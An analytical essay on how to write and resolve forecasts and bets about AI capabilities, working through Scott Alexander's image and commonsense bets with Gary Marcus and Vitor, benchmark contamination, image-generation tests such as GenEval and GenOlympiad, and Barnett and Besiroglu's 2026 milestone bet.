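Mathematics offers unusually good evidence because Lean can check a proof of any length. But Lean shows only that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean, so a criterion should name someone to compare that statement with the original problem. Lean proofs also don't show whether a human helped. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, so a forecast about unaided work would have been hard to settle for the rest. OpenAI also withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others within days, so it is safer to wait about a month before resolving a forecast based on a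 new proof.

### When nobody runs the test

Some forecasts fail because nobody tries the task. Forecasters once considered asking when an AI without hard-coded knowledge would beat people at Angry Birds, a game about knocking down structures with a catapult. There was a yearly competition, but few researchers seemed interested and performance had declined. Forecasters would mostly have been predicting whether a competent team would choose to enter.

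Even when a test is run, developers may also decline to take part. First Proof's second round had stricter rules, and only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to them. A forecast of how Google's best model would do in that round would have had no result to resolve on.

A benchmark can also go out of use before the deadline. Researchers tend to move to a new one when the old one becomes too easy or unfashionable, and then nobody reports the latest models' scores on the old one. A question about high-school mathematics included a fallback for this case. It would resolve yes if a neural network scored at least 70% by 2021 on a set of problems that DeepMind had published in 2019. It would also resolve yes if a council of experts thought it 95% likely that a competent lab could build such a model, or was 95% confident that a result on some other benchmark was equally impressive. The question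 could therefore be resolved without a reported score, but forecasters had to predict the experts' opinions as well as the score.

If the test is not run, the question can be resolved as no or declared void. Resolving it as no favours the sceptic, who could win because a company refused access. Voiding it gives anyone who expects to lose a reason to obstruct the test, although it looks neutral. The simplest protection is for both sides to pay for the test when they make the bet.

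### Who decides

A named individual can decide quickly and use judgement when the wording doesn't settle the question. Ren and Khoja chose Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, to judge both their forecasts about mathematical research. Litt knows the field and has shown that he can change his mind. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reported in August 2026 that he had conceded his own bet about whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. But one person may fall ill, lose interest or have a stake in the answer. The risk is greatest when a bettor is also the judge, so Alexander and Vitor named an outsider to settle any disagreement over their image bet.

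A panel can continue if a member leaves, and it limits the effect of one person's quirks. Marcus's later bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, uses a panel. Each side can choose one member and let those two choose a third. Panels are slower and cost more, and the first two members may each favor the side that chose them, leaving the decision to the third.

Writers of AI questions have also proposed resolution councils, standing groups of experts who rule on questions from many forecasters. A council can take on questions that public records would not settle. For example, somebody in 2000 might have predicted that by 2020 AI could learn superhuman Othello just by playing against itself. The technology of 2020 very probably could have done this, but if nobody had built the program, the forecast would have failed on a strict reading. A council could rule on whether an attempt would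 have succeeded. It could also publish its decisions so that later forecasters would know how it interprets a term. However, a council of volunteers may not last until a distant deadline.

Staff at a forecasting platform such as Metaculus usually have no stake in any one question and can apply the same practices to thousands of questions. They may know less about a specialised subject than a council would, and if a question's wording doesn't determine an answer, they can do little except annul it.

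AI models are the cheapest resolvers, and Bosse and colleagues measured their accuracy. They used three copies of an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro to resolve their 1,499 questions, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 when the three disagreed. The expert rechecked 100 questions, taking 13 minutes on average for each. From this recheck, Bosse and colleagues estimated that about 96% of the questions were sound and that the system resolved about 95% correctly. Because the sample was small, the share of unsound questions could plausibly be from 1% to 8%, and the share of wrong resolutions from 2% to 10%.

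The AI resolvers were worst at recognising questions that had no valid answer. The expert would have annulled three of the 100, all because the required data was unavailable, and the system identified only one. Without Claude, the Gemini agents would have annulled none of the 1,499. Outside forecasters who read 149 of the questions in advance rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, a higher share than the 96% figure suggests.

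These results probably overstate how well AI resolvers would judge AI progress. Bosse and colleagues kept only about one in nine of the questions their system drafted, and the topics included court cases, markets, diplomacy and hurricanes. Official records settle many such questions, but they don't show whether a model is "great". Using a company's model to decide whether that company's newest product has passed also creates a conflict of interest.

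### Rewriting the ten-year-old forecast

Alexander's 66% forecast on Astral Codex Ten was for "few or no embarrassing errors", and he gave beating a ten-year-old as a possible example. A model could score higher than ten-year-olds on average and still make mistakes that none of them would make, so a rewritten criterion has to test both average performance and embarrassing errors. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts much the same combination, with models winning praise for olympiad mathematics but making basic mistakes "a 5-year-old would never make".

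The number of questions comes first, because a short test is mostly noise. If a model would get a share p of all such questions right, its score on n randomly chosen ones typically misses p by about one standard error:

Standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Alexander used six prompts when he compared two versions of GPT-3. With 6 questions and 80% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 6) = 0.16, or 16 percentage points. A model with 80% accuracy would get all six right about 26% of the time and exactly four right about 25% of the time, so a single run can easily make it look much better or worse than it is. With 200 questions, the standard error falls to about 3 points.

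The questions also have to be new. Marcus publishes his examples, and commenters on *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* suspected that GPT-4 had picked up some of them in training. The comparison group should be large, because one child may be unusually bright or bored. A workable version might look like this, with "the believer" standing for whoever takes Alexander's side:

| Clause | Rewritten rule |
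|---|---|
| Systems | One language model that the public can use, named by the believer |
| Task | 200 unpublished questions, 40 each on biological, physical, social and practical reasoning and on keeping track of people and objects; half are easy, meaning that at least 19 of 20 children in a trial got them right |
| Pass mark | At least 6 points above the average of 100 ten-year-olds, with no more than 2 of the 100 easy questions wrong |
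| Attempts | One sitting, with one answer to each question |
| Help and tools | No rewording, web search or outside software; the model may write out its reasoning, and the children may use pencil and paper |
| Date | The sitting takes place by 30 November 2029 |
| Evidence | The resolver publishes every question, answer and mark by 31 December 2029 |
| Resolver | Three people, one chosen by each side and the third by those two, who mark retyped answers without knowing which came from the model |
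| If nobody runs the test | Both sides pay for it in advance; the resolver names a model if the believer has not done so by 1 September 2029; if the sitting still cannot happen, the forecast is void |

Marcus and Davis used these five kinds of question in 2020 to classify GPT-3's failures, so a sceptic could hardly call them irrelevant. Because outside software is banned, nobody has to decide whether a model with a symbolic tool is "based on deep learning", the phrase that Marcus found too vague. The ban does not show whether the developer used symbolic software in training, so a sceptic who cared about that would need another clause.

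The margin of 6 points is about twice the standard error. If the children average 80%, the model needs 86%, or 172 correct answers. A model no better than the children would reach that score by luck about 2% of the time, while one with a true accuracy of 90% would reach it about 97% of the time. The children's average is also uncertain, but much less so because there are 100 of them. If the children averaged 95%, no model could lead by 6 points, so the writers would have to make the other 100 questions hard enough to bring the average down to about 80%.

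The limit on easy questions deals with embarrassing errors. A model that gets 1% of such questions wrong would make at most two mistakes 92% of the time, compared with 12% for a model that gets 5% wrong. Someone who thinks "few" should mean one error in 1,000 would need a much longer test.

Alexander's forecast is still formally unresolved in December 2026. He named no resolver, and the forecast has three years left. Given how far models have come since GPT-3, a current model would very probably beat the average ten-year-old on written questions, so 66% now looks too low for that part. The part about embarrassing errors is less certain, because success at research mathematics does not show how often a model gets easy questions about everyday life wrong. A few weeks of work with some schools could answer both questions.

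### What precision can cost

Even the rewritten test covers only short written questions. Marcus's main worry was that language models have no reliable picture of the world, and someone who shares it may care more about whether a model can keep track of a patient's medicines for a month. A longer, more realistic test would address that worry more directly, but it would be harder to mark and repeat.

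Ren and Khoja's forecasts differ in how easily they can be checked and how many people would care about the result. Anyone can check whether a model has scored over 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, but few people outside the field care about that number. Many more would care about an AI that writes a film script comparable to a big-budget studio's, but Ren and Khoja ask only that the script be "pretty good", and critics often disagree about scripts. Their forecast about rewriting a large program from C into Rust, a safer programming language, combines testing with human judgment. The new version must pass all of the project's existing automated tests, and after several months the open-source community must mostly agree that it still works.

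An answer can also fit a question's exact wording without addressing what the question was meant to find out. Suppose the question is whether a government will nationalise an AI lab. If the United States nationalises General Motors to protect car manufacturing, the answer could be yes because the company also does research on self-driving cars.

The likelihood ratio can be used to roughly compare precision with relevance. Suppose a precise question has a 90% chance of resolving yes if some claim about AI is true and an 80% chance if it is false. Even with a perfect resolver, a yes has a likelihood ratio of only 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1. A looser question might be closer to what people care about, with chances of 90% and 30%. If its resolver is wrong 10% of the time, the chances of a recorded yes become 82% and 34%, and the ratio is still 2.4. With these numbers, a yes to the looser question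 is stronger evidence until its resolver is wrong about 45% of the time.

That calculation assumes that the resolver's mistakes are random. They often are not when the wording is vague, because people tend to interpret "pretty good" in whichever way supports the view they already hold. If a resolver would answer yes whatever the model did, their answer provides no evidence about the model. The choice of resolver therefore matters more when the question is vaguer.

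## Fixed prompts and what passing them shows

Writing the exact test questions into a forecast leaves the resolver less to decide. A prompt is the text a user gives a model. A sceptic who publishes a prompt that a current model gets wrong has in effect written a test for later models. Marcus and Davis published dozens of such prompts in 2020, and Alexander bet $100 on five others in 2022. Later models passed the best-known ones, but sceptics and their opponents still disagree about what that showed.

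### Retesting GPT-3's failures

In August 2020, Marcus and Davis described six of GPT-3's mistakes in MIT Technology Review. In one, a person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued the story with the person's death. Alexander gave the same six prompts to a newer GPT-3 in June 2022 and reported on Astral Codex Ten that it got four right. He gave half credit for a fifth, about a lawyer thinking of wearing a bathing suit to court, because the continuation treated this as a bad idea but one the court might excuse. The model failed the sixth, in which Penny tells Janet not to buy Jack a top because he already has one, by adding that Jack would "like a bottom".

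The six prompts came from a longer list. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, reported 157 tests of about 80 different prompts, mostly at two settings each. GPT-3 got 71 right and 70 wrong, with 16 flawed answers in between. After Alexander's post, they ran 80 prompts from the list on the newer model, which got 40 right and 32 wrong, with 8 flawed (Davis and Marcus, 2022, *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*). The success rate rose from 45% to 50%, which could easily be chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points. They also noticed that the newer model gave fewer bizarre answers and made subtler mistakes, an improvement that the success rate doesn't measure.

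Davis thought that Alexander's choice of prompts had exaggerated the improvement. Alexander had retested only prompts that the old version got wrong, so he could not have detected what Davis, as quoted by Marcus, called "backsliding". Some did occur. For example, GPT-3 correctly answered in 2020 that if two of six frogs leave a log and three more join, there are seven frogs, but the 2022 version answered five.

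Suppose a model gets any prompt right half the time, at random. Out of 100 prompts, it gets about 50 wrong. If a tester reruns those 50, the same model will get about 25 right, so half the failures will seem fixed. It would also get about 25 of its earlier successes wrong, but the tester never reruns those. On six past failures, this unchanged model would get at least four right 34% of the time.

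GPT-3 was less random than that. It gave Alexander and Davis almost the same answer about the lawyer. But its answer about the grape juice was clearly right when Alexander ran the prompt and "flawed" when Davis and Marcus did. Some of Alexander's four successes could have been luck, so four out of six is weak evidence that the model had improved. Rerunning the whole list, including the prompts that the old model got right, takes little extra work and removes the bias from retesting only its failures.

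Soon after GPT-4 came out, a forum user gave it the 15 prompts in Alexander's post, which were these six and nine others that GPT-2 had failed. GPT-4 got all 15 right. A model that was right half the time would do that about once in 33,000 tries, so luck doesn't explain the result. Either GPT-4 was much better at such problems or its training data had included these ones. Blog posts about the prompts mostly repeated the older models' wrong answers, so training on them might not have helped. But OpenAI kept its training data secret, so nobody outside the company could rule out that it had added correct answers.

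### The image bet

Alexander's bet with Vitor was about compositionality, which here means arranging the parts of a picture as the prompt describes. In 2022 DALL-E 2 usually drew the right objects but arranged them in the most common way. When asked for a fox wearing lipstick in an astronaut's arms, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought truly solving this problem was "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a general artificial intelligence.

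Alexander and Vitor agreed on five prompts. On 1 June 2025, Alexander would choose the best image generator available, and they would use it to make ten pictures for each prompt. A prompt would pass if at least one of its pictures was correct in every detail, and Alexander needed three passes to win $100. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, would settle any disagreement about the result. Vitor accepted him as judge although he had publicly argued for one side of the wider dispute in *The Scaling Hypothesis*.

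Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* describes how successive models did on the prompts. DALL-E 2 had passed none of them when the men made the bet.

| Prompt | Imagen, September 2022, scored by Alexander | Same pictures, scored by Surge AI | DALL-E 3, January 2024, scored by Surge AI | Imagen 3, December 2024, scored by Alexander | GPT-4o, June 2025, confirmed by Gwern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
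| Stained glass: a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Digital art: a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick | No | No | No | No | Yes |
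| Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had passed three prompts. He had also tried Google's Parti, which passed two and got a third right on the eleventh picture, one more than the bet allowed. Imagen would not draw people, so Alexander had replaced them with robots, which was not in the original terms. He accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer because he thought the substitution had made that prompt harder.

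His readers disagreed, and Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge AI, asked ten of its raters to judge the pictures. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. They split five to five on the best llama because some thought the object at its rear was a globe, or that it was not attached to the tail. None thought the robot looked like a farmer or stood in a cathedral. Surge AI also showed raters the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. In the published sample of guesses, nobody mentioned a farmer, a cathedral or a bell on a tail. Hiding the prompts is a good check because raters are more likely to see a detail, such as the bell, if they already know it should be there.

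Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait. When Chen's team judged DALL-E 3 in January 2024, it accepted the cat and the farmer but could not find the llama's bell or the raven's key in the right place. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), which depended on a model winning to Chen's satisfaction in 2023, shows a community forecast of 90%. Alexander reported that prediction markets stood at 62%. The answer was no, so a 90% forecast received a Brier score of 0.81. Forecasters had to predict both how good the models would get and how strict Chen would be, and some traders were furious with him.

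By December 2024 Alexander thought Imagen 3 had passed three prompts, which would have been enough to win the bet. He couldn't reach Chen to confirm it, so he left the bet open. On 1 June 2025 a reader gave the prompts to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT then used for pictures, and it got all five right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. The basketball's color was slightly doubtful, but Gwern was willing to call it red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

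Vitor conceded, but complained that Alexander had adjusted the terms, claimed victory, retracted the claim and claimed victory again, all without consulting him. Alexander agreed in *Open Thread 390* that this was bad behaviour and apologised. The changed terms mattered to the result because substituting robots affected whether the farmer counted, and whether Alexander had won in September 2022 depended on the farmer and the llama.

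### What the best of ten pictures measures

The terms required a model to get each picture right only once in ten attempts. If a share r of its pictures are right, and each attempt is independent, the chance that a prompt passes is:

1 − (1 − r)¹⁰

With r = 0.1, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A model that gets nine pictures in ten wrong would thus pass most of the prompts. Its chance of passing at least three of the five is the sum of the chances of passing exactly three, four and five:

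10 × 0.65³ × 0.35² + 5 × 0.65⁴ × 0.35 + 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.77

| Share of pictures that are right | Chance that a prompt passes with ten pictures | Chance of winning with ten pictures each | Chance of winning with one picture each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 6% |
| 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 50% |

Assuming that the attempts are independent overstates how much ten of them help when a model's mistakes are systematic. A model that always hangs the bell around the llama's neck, for example, will fail however many pictures it makes. But the terms also let Alexander choose the model, and he could try several first. Vitor soon realised that taking the best picture made the task too easy, though he did not try to change the terms.

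GPT-4o's result was much stronger than the bet required. A model that gets 10% of such pictures right would get all five right on the first try once in 100,000 attempts, and one that gets 50% right would do so 3% of the time. Alexander said the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which got some pictures right "by coincidence".

Someone who wants to know how reliably a model follows instructions should count every picture it makes. Counting only the best of several makes sense for an illustrator, who can throw away the bad ones. In GenEval, a widely used test of image generators, testers make four pictures for each prompt and report the share of all the pictures that are right, as *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) explains in its supplementary material.

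Rewording can have the same effect as extra attempts. GPT-3 continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", where Marcus expected "English". Alexander objected that people in New Jersey rarely boast of being fluent in English, and when he asked about a Trenton resident's first language instead, GPT-3 answered English. His objection is fair, but a tester who rewords only the failed prompts gives the model extra attempts that will raise its score even if the original wording was clear.

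### Marcus's reply to the victory claim

In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, published the day after Alexander's announcement, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet and that image generators had improved. But Alexander had described the bet as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality", and Marcus argued that success on five prompts could not show that it had.

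Because the prompts had been public for three years, they or close copies of them could have gotten into a model's training data, which is called contamination. A company could have trained on discussions of the bet, or paid contractors to make pictures like the ones it required. Marcus wrote that he had stayed out of the bet in 2022 because developers can fix any specific, known problem without finding a general solution. He added that different mechanisms can produce the same output, so a few correct pictures are weak evidence of how a model made them.

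Marcus also found half a dozen clear new failures in under an hour. When he asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, it failed four times in a row. In one picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel. Marcus predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

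Alexander answered that he had already dealt with most of this. His own post included a harder prompt that GPT-4o failed, in which a fox wearing lipstick holds a basketball and reads a newspaper while a raven with a key sits on its shoulder. He compared the model to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once, although he admitted he could not prove this and that the model, unlike the person, has the request in front of it. On contamination, he said it was easy to show that GPT-4o succeeded on other prompts of about the same difficulty, and pointed to a reader's example.

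Alexander has the better argument on contamination, and some of the evidence for it comes from Marcus. GPT-4o had correctly drawn a nightclub scene in which a scientist held a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. Memorising the bet's five prompts would not have helped with this one, which Marcus seems to have made up for the occasion. OpenAI might have trained on many pictures of the same general kind, but a model that has learned to draw new pictures of that kind has learned more than the answers to five prompts.

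Marcus is right about mastery, and Alexander's fox supports his view. But the failures do not show that GPT-4o had no compositional ability. If a model gets each detail right 90% of the time, it would get a picture with five details right 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time, and one with twelve details, roughly the number in the stage prompt, only 28% of the time. It would fail the stage prompt four times in a row 27% of the time. A model can therefore fail Marcus's prompt and pass Alexander's just because Marcus's has more details.

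That calculation treats all details alike, which makes GPT-4o look better than it should. The mistakes Marcus described mostly moved the picture towards what is normal, such as two arms, or wheels on a bicycle. Random mistakes would not consistently go in that direction. The pattern fits Marcus's view that these systems rely heavily on what is common in their training data, and Alexander's comparison with human memory explains it less well.

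*Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2025) is a more careful retest of 17 prompts about odd combinations of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. Davis gave ChatGPT three chances at each prompt and told it what was wrong after each failure. In November 2024 it had failed 11 of them. In July 2025 GPT-4o failed only four of those 11. It still could not draw an aeroplane with eagle's wings in place of its own, or a bicycle without wheels that had a proper chain. Davis also reran the prompts ChatGPT had passed earlier, so the improvement does not come from testing only past failures. However, the prompts were public, and contamination could account for part of it.

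The result of the bet was strong evidence against Vitor's view that drawing these scenes required something close to general intelligence. It was little evidence either way about Marcus's view, because he had expected that a model might pass without the general ability.

### Passing a test without the ability

In 1904 a horse called Clever Hans was famous for doing arithmetic. Asked for the sum of 12 and 13, he stamped his foot 25 times. Marcus (2022) recounted in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, a reply to Alexander's first victory claim, that the horse was watching his trainer and stopped when he sensed tension. A psychologist later exposed this by keeping the arithmetic the same but using questioners who did not know the answers, so Hans could no longer tell from their reactions when to stop.

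When a language model passes a test without having the ability being tested, it is often relying on memory. In *How Not to Test GPT-3*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus and Davis discussed a claim that GPT-3 had acquired theory of mind, the understanding that other people have their own beliefs. The evidence came from famous experiments in which a child has to predict where someone will look for an object that was moved in their absence. Psychologists can safely reuse a standard test on three-year-olds because the children have not read about it. But scientists had cited the two original papers more than 11,000 times, and GPT-3 could describe the experiments in detail. ChatGPT made mistakes when the object was a bookmark instead of a toy.

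Ideally, Marcus and Davis would have retrained GPT-3 without any mention of the experiments and tested it again, but they knew nobody would pay for that. A cheaper substitute is to compare published prompts with new ones of equal difficulty. If a model gets 95% of the published prompts right and 60% of the new ones, publication probably accounts for most of the gap. If it gets 95% of both, memorising the published answers does not explain its score. With 100 prompts of each kind, the standard error of the gap in the first case is about 5 points, so the test can detect only a large effect.

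Some sceptics would not treat even a clean pass as an answer to their question. The psychologist Steven Pinker regards the prompts as scientific probes of whether the human capacity for language works like GPT-3. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, he compared the models to aeroplanes, which can match or outdo a bird by working in a different way. A correct picture of a llama is better evidence for a forecast about what models can do than for a theory about how people think.

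### Keeping the answers out of training

The most direct protection is to keep the prompts secret. Vitor could have given Gwern five sealed prompts in 2022 and published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text that would later prove nobody had changed the prompts. But secrecy prevents the other side from checking that the prompts are fair. It also usually lasts only one test, because running a prompt on a company's service sends it to the company.

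A sceptic can instead write the prompts on the day of the test, so that nobody can train a model on them beforehand. Marcus does this informally. He replaced his well-known request for a horse riding an astronaut by asking ChatGPT for a tree on top of a monkey, and he changed the details when he returned to the rabbit with four ears. However, a sceptic who keeps trying prompts until one fails has the same advantage that Alexander had with ten pictures. If a model gets 99% of new prompts right, someone who tries 100 of them has a 63% chance of finding at least one failure. The two sides need to agree on the number of prompts beforehand and count all the results.

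The third option is to define a class of prompts and draw from it at random. A template such as "a picture in this style of this person in this place holding this animal wearing this object", with 20 choices for each of the five blanks, gives 3.2 million prompts. Both sides can inspect the template and agree that it is fair, and a random sample of 100 prompts would estimate the model's success rate with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. GenEval builds its 553 prompts from similar templates, filled with random objects, colours, numbers and positions.

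But a developer can train on the class of prompts that a test uses. *UniEvo-VL* (2026), which describes a way for models to improve by learning from their own output, used training prompts in GenEval's format. None of them matched any of the 553 test prompts, so there was no leak in the narrow sense. The work also used a newer test, GenEval 2, partly because heavy reuse of the original might have led to special tuning or contamination that affected scores. For GenEval 2, the researchers built 50,000 practice prompts and kept the official 800 for the final test. A high score after such training shows that the model can handle that class of prompts, but gives much less reason to expect success with a prompt outside it, such as one for a three-headed bear.

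A fixed test's marking can also go out of date. GenEval's automatic marker uses an older vision program to look for objects in each picture. *EPIC* (2026), a study of how to make pictures match their prompts, used GPT-5.5 to recheck 227 pictures that GenEval had marked wrong, and it judged 190 of them (84%) to be right. A forecast that a model would reach a certain GenEval score could therefore have failed because of marking errors. GPT-5.5 makes mistakes too, but probably not enough to explain a figure that high.

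GenEval 2 is harder, with three to ten elements in each prompt, but some of its prompts are already too easy. *CAST* (2026) found that FLUX.2-dev, an open-weight image model, scored at least 95% on 150 of the 800 prompts before any special training, and another model did so on 93. Such prompts show almost nothing about which model is better, and including them in the average makes differences on the other prompts look smaller than they are.

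A rewritten image bet could combine random sampling with prompts that the sceptic writes. Gwern might draw 50 prompts from an agreed template on the day, and Vitor might write 50 more, none with more than six details. The model would get one attempt at each prompt. Raters who did not know which side had written the prompt would check each detail separately, and Alexander would need 80 of the 100 pictures to be correct. A model that gets 70% of such pictures right would reach 80 by luck about 2% of the time, and one that gets 90% right would almost always pass. A much higher score on the template than on Vitor's prompts would show how far the model's skill extended beyond the agreed class.

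### Marcus's counterexamples and current models

Marcus's stage prompt has been public since July 2025, so a correct picture today would count for less than it would have then. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of it on a 2026 model. His similar prompts have had mixed results. In June 2025, Marcus reported in *Image generation* that Google's Imagen 4 had failed all four attempts to draw a horse riding an astronaut. OpenAI's o3 did better on some of his old examples but failed a new one, which asked for a woman who writes left-handed and has her watch on the other wrist. A reader of Alexander's blog then asked ChatGPT for a horse riding a cowboy and got one.

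Later that year, Marcus's *What scaling does and doesn't buy you* praised the graphics of Google's Nano Banana but found that it still did poorly with parts and wholes. When OpenAI released another image engine, someone sent Marcus a labelled bicycle it had drawn, apparently believing that it had met his old challenge. In *ChatGPT's "powerful new image engine"*, Marcus agreed that it looked better than earlier attempts, but the large rear gear was labelled "rear brake". Because labelled bicycles are common online, he asked for an unusually tall tandem with a rack and panniers, and the engine drew a derailleur inside the back wheel. Marcus admitted that the average person could not draw this either, so the prompt tests specialist knowledge more than the everyday understanding that he and Alexander had argued about.

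Publishing a prompt does not guarantee that later models will pass it. The blogger Will Keleher asks each new image generator for a spider without its left front leg. Keleher's *Nano Banana 2 Partially Passes the Seven-legged Spider Test* reports a clear improvement on earlier models, although Nano Banana 2 altered the wrong legs. *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can't Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want* reports that the newer model removed a whole leg, but again not the right one.

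A larger test, *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It has 801 prompts, written with AI help, each with at least one requirement that is very hard to meet. One requires 23 dice that add up to 131, and another requires a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. For most of the hard requirements, the marking system draws boxes or lines on the picture and a program then counts or measures them. The strict score is the percentage of pictures that meet every requirement. One group of prompts contradicts common sense, which makes it the closest match to Marcus's examples.

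| System | Strict score, all prompts | Strict score, prompts that contradict common sense |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 23.0 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 27.8 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, with prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing by writing code | 40.5 | 38.4 |

GPT-Image-1, the developer version of the generator that won Alexander's bet, met every requirement in only about one GenOlympiad picture in 20. This shows that a perfect score on five prompts can fall far short of general mastery. It does not overturn the bet, because Hu and colleagues deliberately looked for prompts that models fail. GPT-Image-2.5, which OpenAI released on 8 September 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*), still fails about three-quarters of the prompts that contradict common sense. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026)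 also tests such prompts, and its scoring instructions include a warning to the AI marker that all models "often default to normal objects".

Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026) argue in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* that larger models of the same kind will not fix this, because training data almost never state what a picture lacks and the way these models process a prompt is unsuited to strict logic. The first reason fits the example of the bicycle without wheels. But OpenAI's image models have improved with every release that GenOlympiad covers, and having GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompts more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's score without any change to the image model. On prompts that require a calculation, such as the dice, the strict score rose from 6.5 to 55.8. Much of the failure on those prompts was in working out what to draw, which a language model can do in advance.

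GPT-6 Astra did best by writing a program that draws the picture, though the results were less attractive. Marcus could reasonably describe that as a language model using symbols, and Alexander as a better pattern-matcher that has learned to write code. A new bet on Marcus's forecast for the end of 2027 would have to say whether pictures drawn this way count. It would also have to define "easy to find", and Marcus's own six failures in an hour would be a natural starting point. By that standard, he will probably be right about image models working alone. GPT-Image's strict score has roughly tripled since the first version, and if it tripled again by the end of 2027, the model would still fail more than half of GenOlympiad's prompts.

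## Benchmark scores and competition results as thresholds

The image bet depended on five prompts that Alexander and Vitor had chosen and on a judge they both had to trust. Many forecasters avoid this by naming a score on a published benchmark or a medal in a contest, so that people with no stake in the argument write the questions. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, is especially attractive because its organisers write six new problems each year.

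Neither bettor controls such a test, but AI companies decide whether their models take it, under what conditions, and often what to publish about the result.

### Seven milestones for 2026

In April 2022 a post on the forum LessWrong put the chance at more than 30% that AI was three to seven years from "extremely dangerous levels of capability". Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who thought this strongly overstated, replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They offered to bet up to $1,000 at even odds that no more than one of seven events would happen by 1 January 2026. Barnett later went through the list and explained what he thought he and Besiroglu had got wrong.

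| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge | The trend pointed to over 90% within a few years, and guessing alone scores 25% |
| A training run using over 10³⁰ operations, or hardware that would cost $1 billion through cloud providers | Computation was doubling every six months, which would easily reach the mark |
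| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed only routine methods |
| Over 80% on the competition-level programming problems in APPS, with one attempt at each | Programs could pass all the test cases without being correct |
| A gold medal at the IMO | Christiano, whose criteria they used, may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that reliably loads and unloads a dishwasher at close to human speed | Still probably right |
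| Tesla's self-driving software making fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime, so the bar was lower than he had intended |

Barnett called benchmarks "fairly neutral markers" because people who expect a sudden leap to superhuman AI and people who expect a gradual rise both think high scores will come first. This makes the terms easier to accept, but it also means only the date of the high scores can count against either view.

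Some readers objected that the bet did not contradict the post, since someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance need not give two of these milestones the 50% chance that would justify an even bet. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of artificial general intelligence, so anyone who thought it might be close should find them much more likely. His argument holds for the academic tests, but less well for the robot and the car, because the post's author had imagined an AI that was extremely good at software but not much better than existing systems at understanding the physical world.

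The rule that two events were enough to lose also made the bet riskier than it looks. If each milestone had a 25% chance and they were independent, the chance of at most one would be:

0.75⁷ + 7 × 0.25 × 0.75⁶ ≈ 0.44

Barnett and Besiroglu would then have been slightly more likely to lose than to win, even though each milestone on its own was unlikely. Progress on one test usually comes with progress on others, which would have improved their odds. If all seven milestones could only have happened together or not at all, they would have had a 75% chance of winning.

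Two people accepted. Tomás B. put up $500 against their $500 on the 2026 terms. Nathan Helm-Burger took a version that ran to 2030, risking $1,500 to win $500.

### Barnett's retrospective

Within months, a new model scored far higher on MATH, and Barnett cut his chance of winning the 2026 bet to about 50%. He had relied on descriptions of MATH as very difficult, but when he later downloaded the problems, he found that Wolfram Alpha, an online calculator, could solve some of them. The previous best score, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, and the researchers had given no larger model the same extra training, so a low score on a new benchmark may just reflect a lack of effort to raise it.

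Barnett concluded that MATH was easier than he had thought, not that language models were better at mathematics. His opponent in the debate replied that Barnett should still expect faster progress, because existing models could evidently already do much of what MATH tests. Both points seem right. Barnett's is a reason to write better milestones, but forecasters also have reason to predict earlier dates.

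Manifold is a prediction market, where people trade on the answers to questions and the price serves as a probability. In a comment on its question *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett said he expected to lose because he had overestimated how far away advanced AI was and had not noticed that extrapolating past trends predicted a loss "unless progress slows down by a lot".

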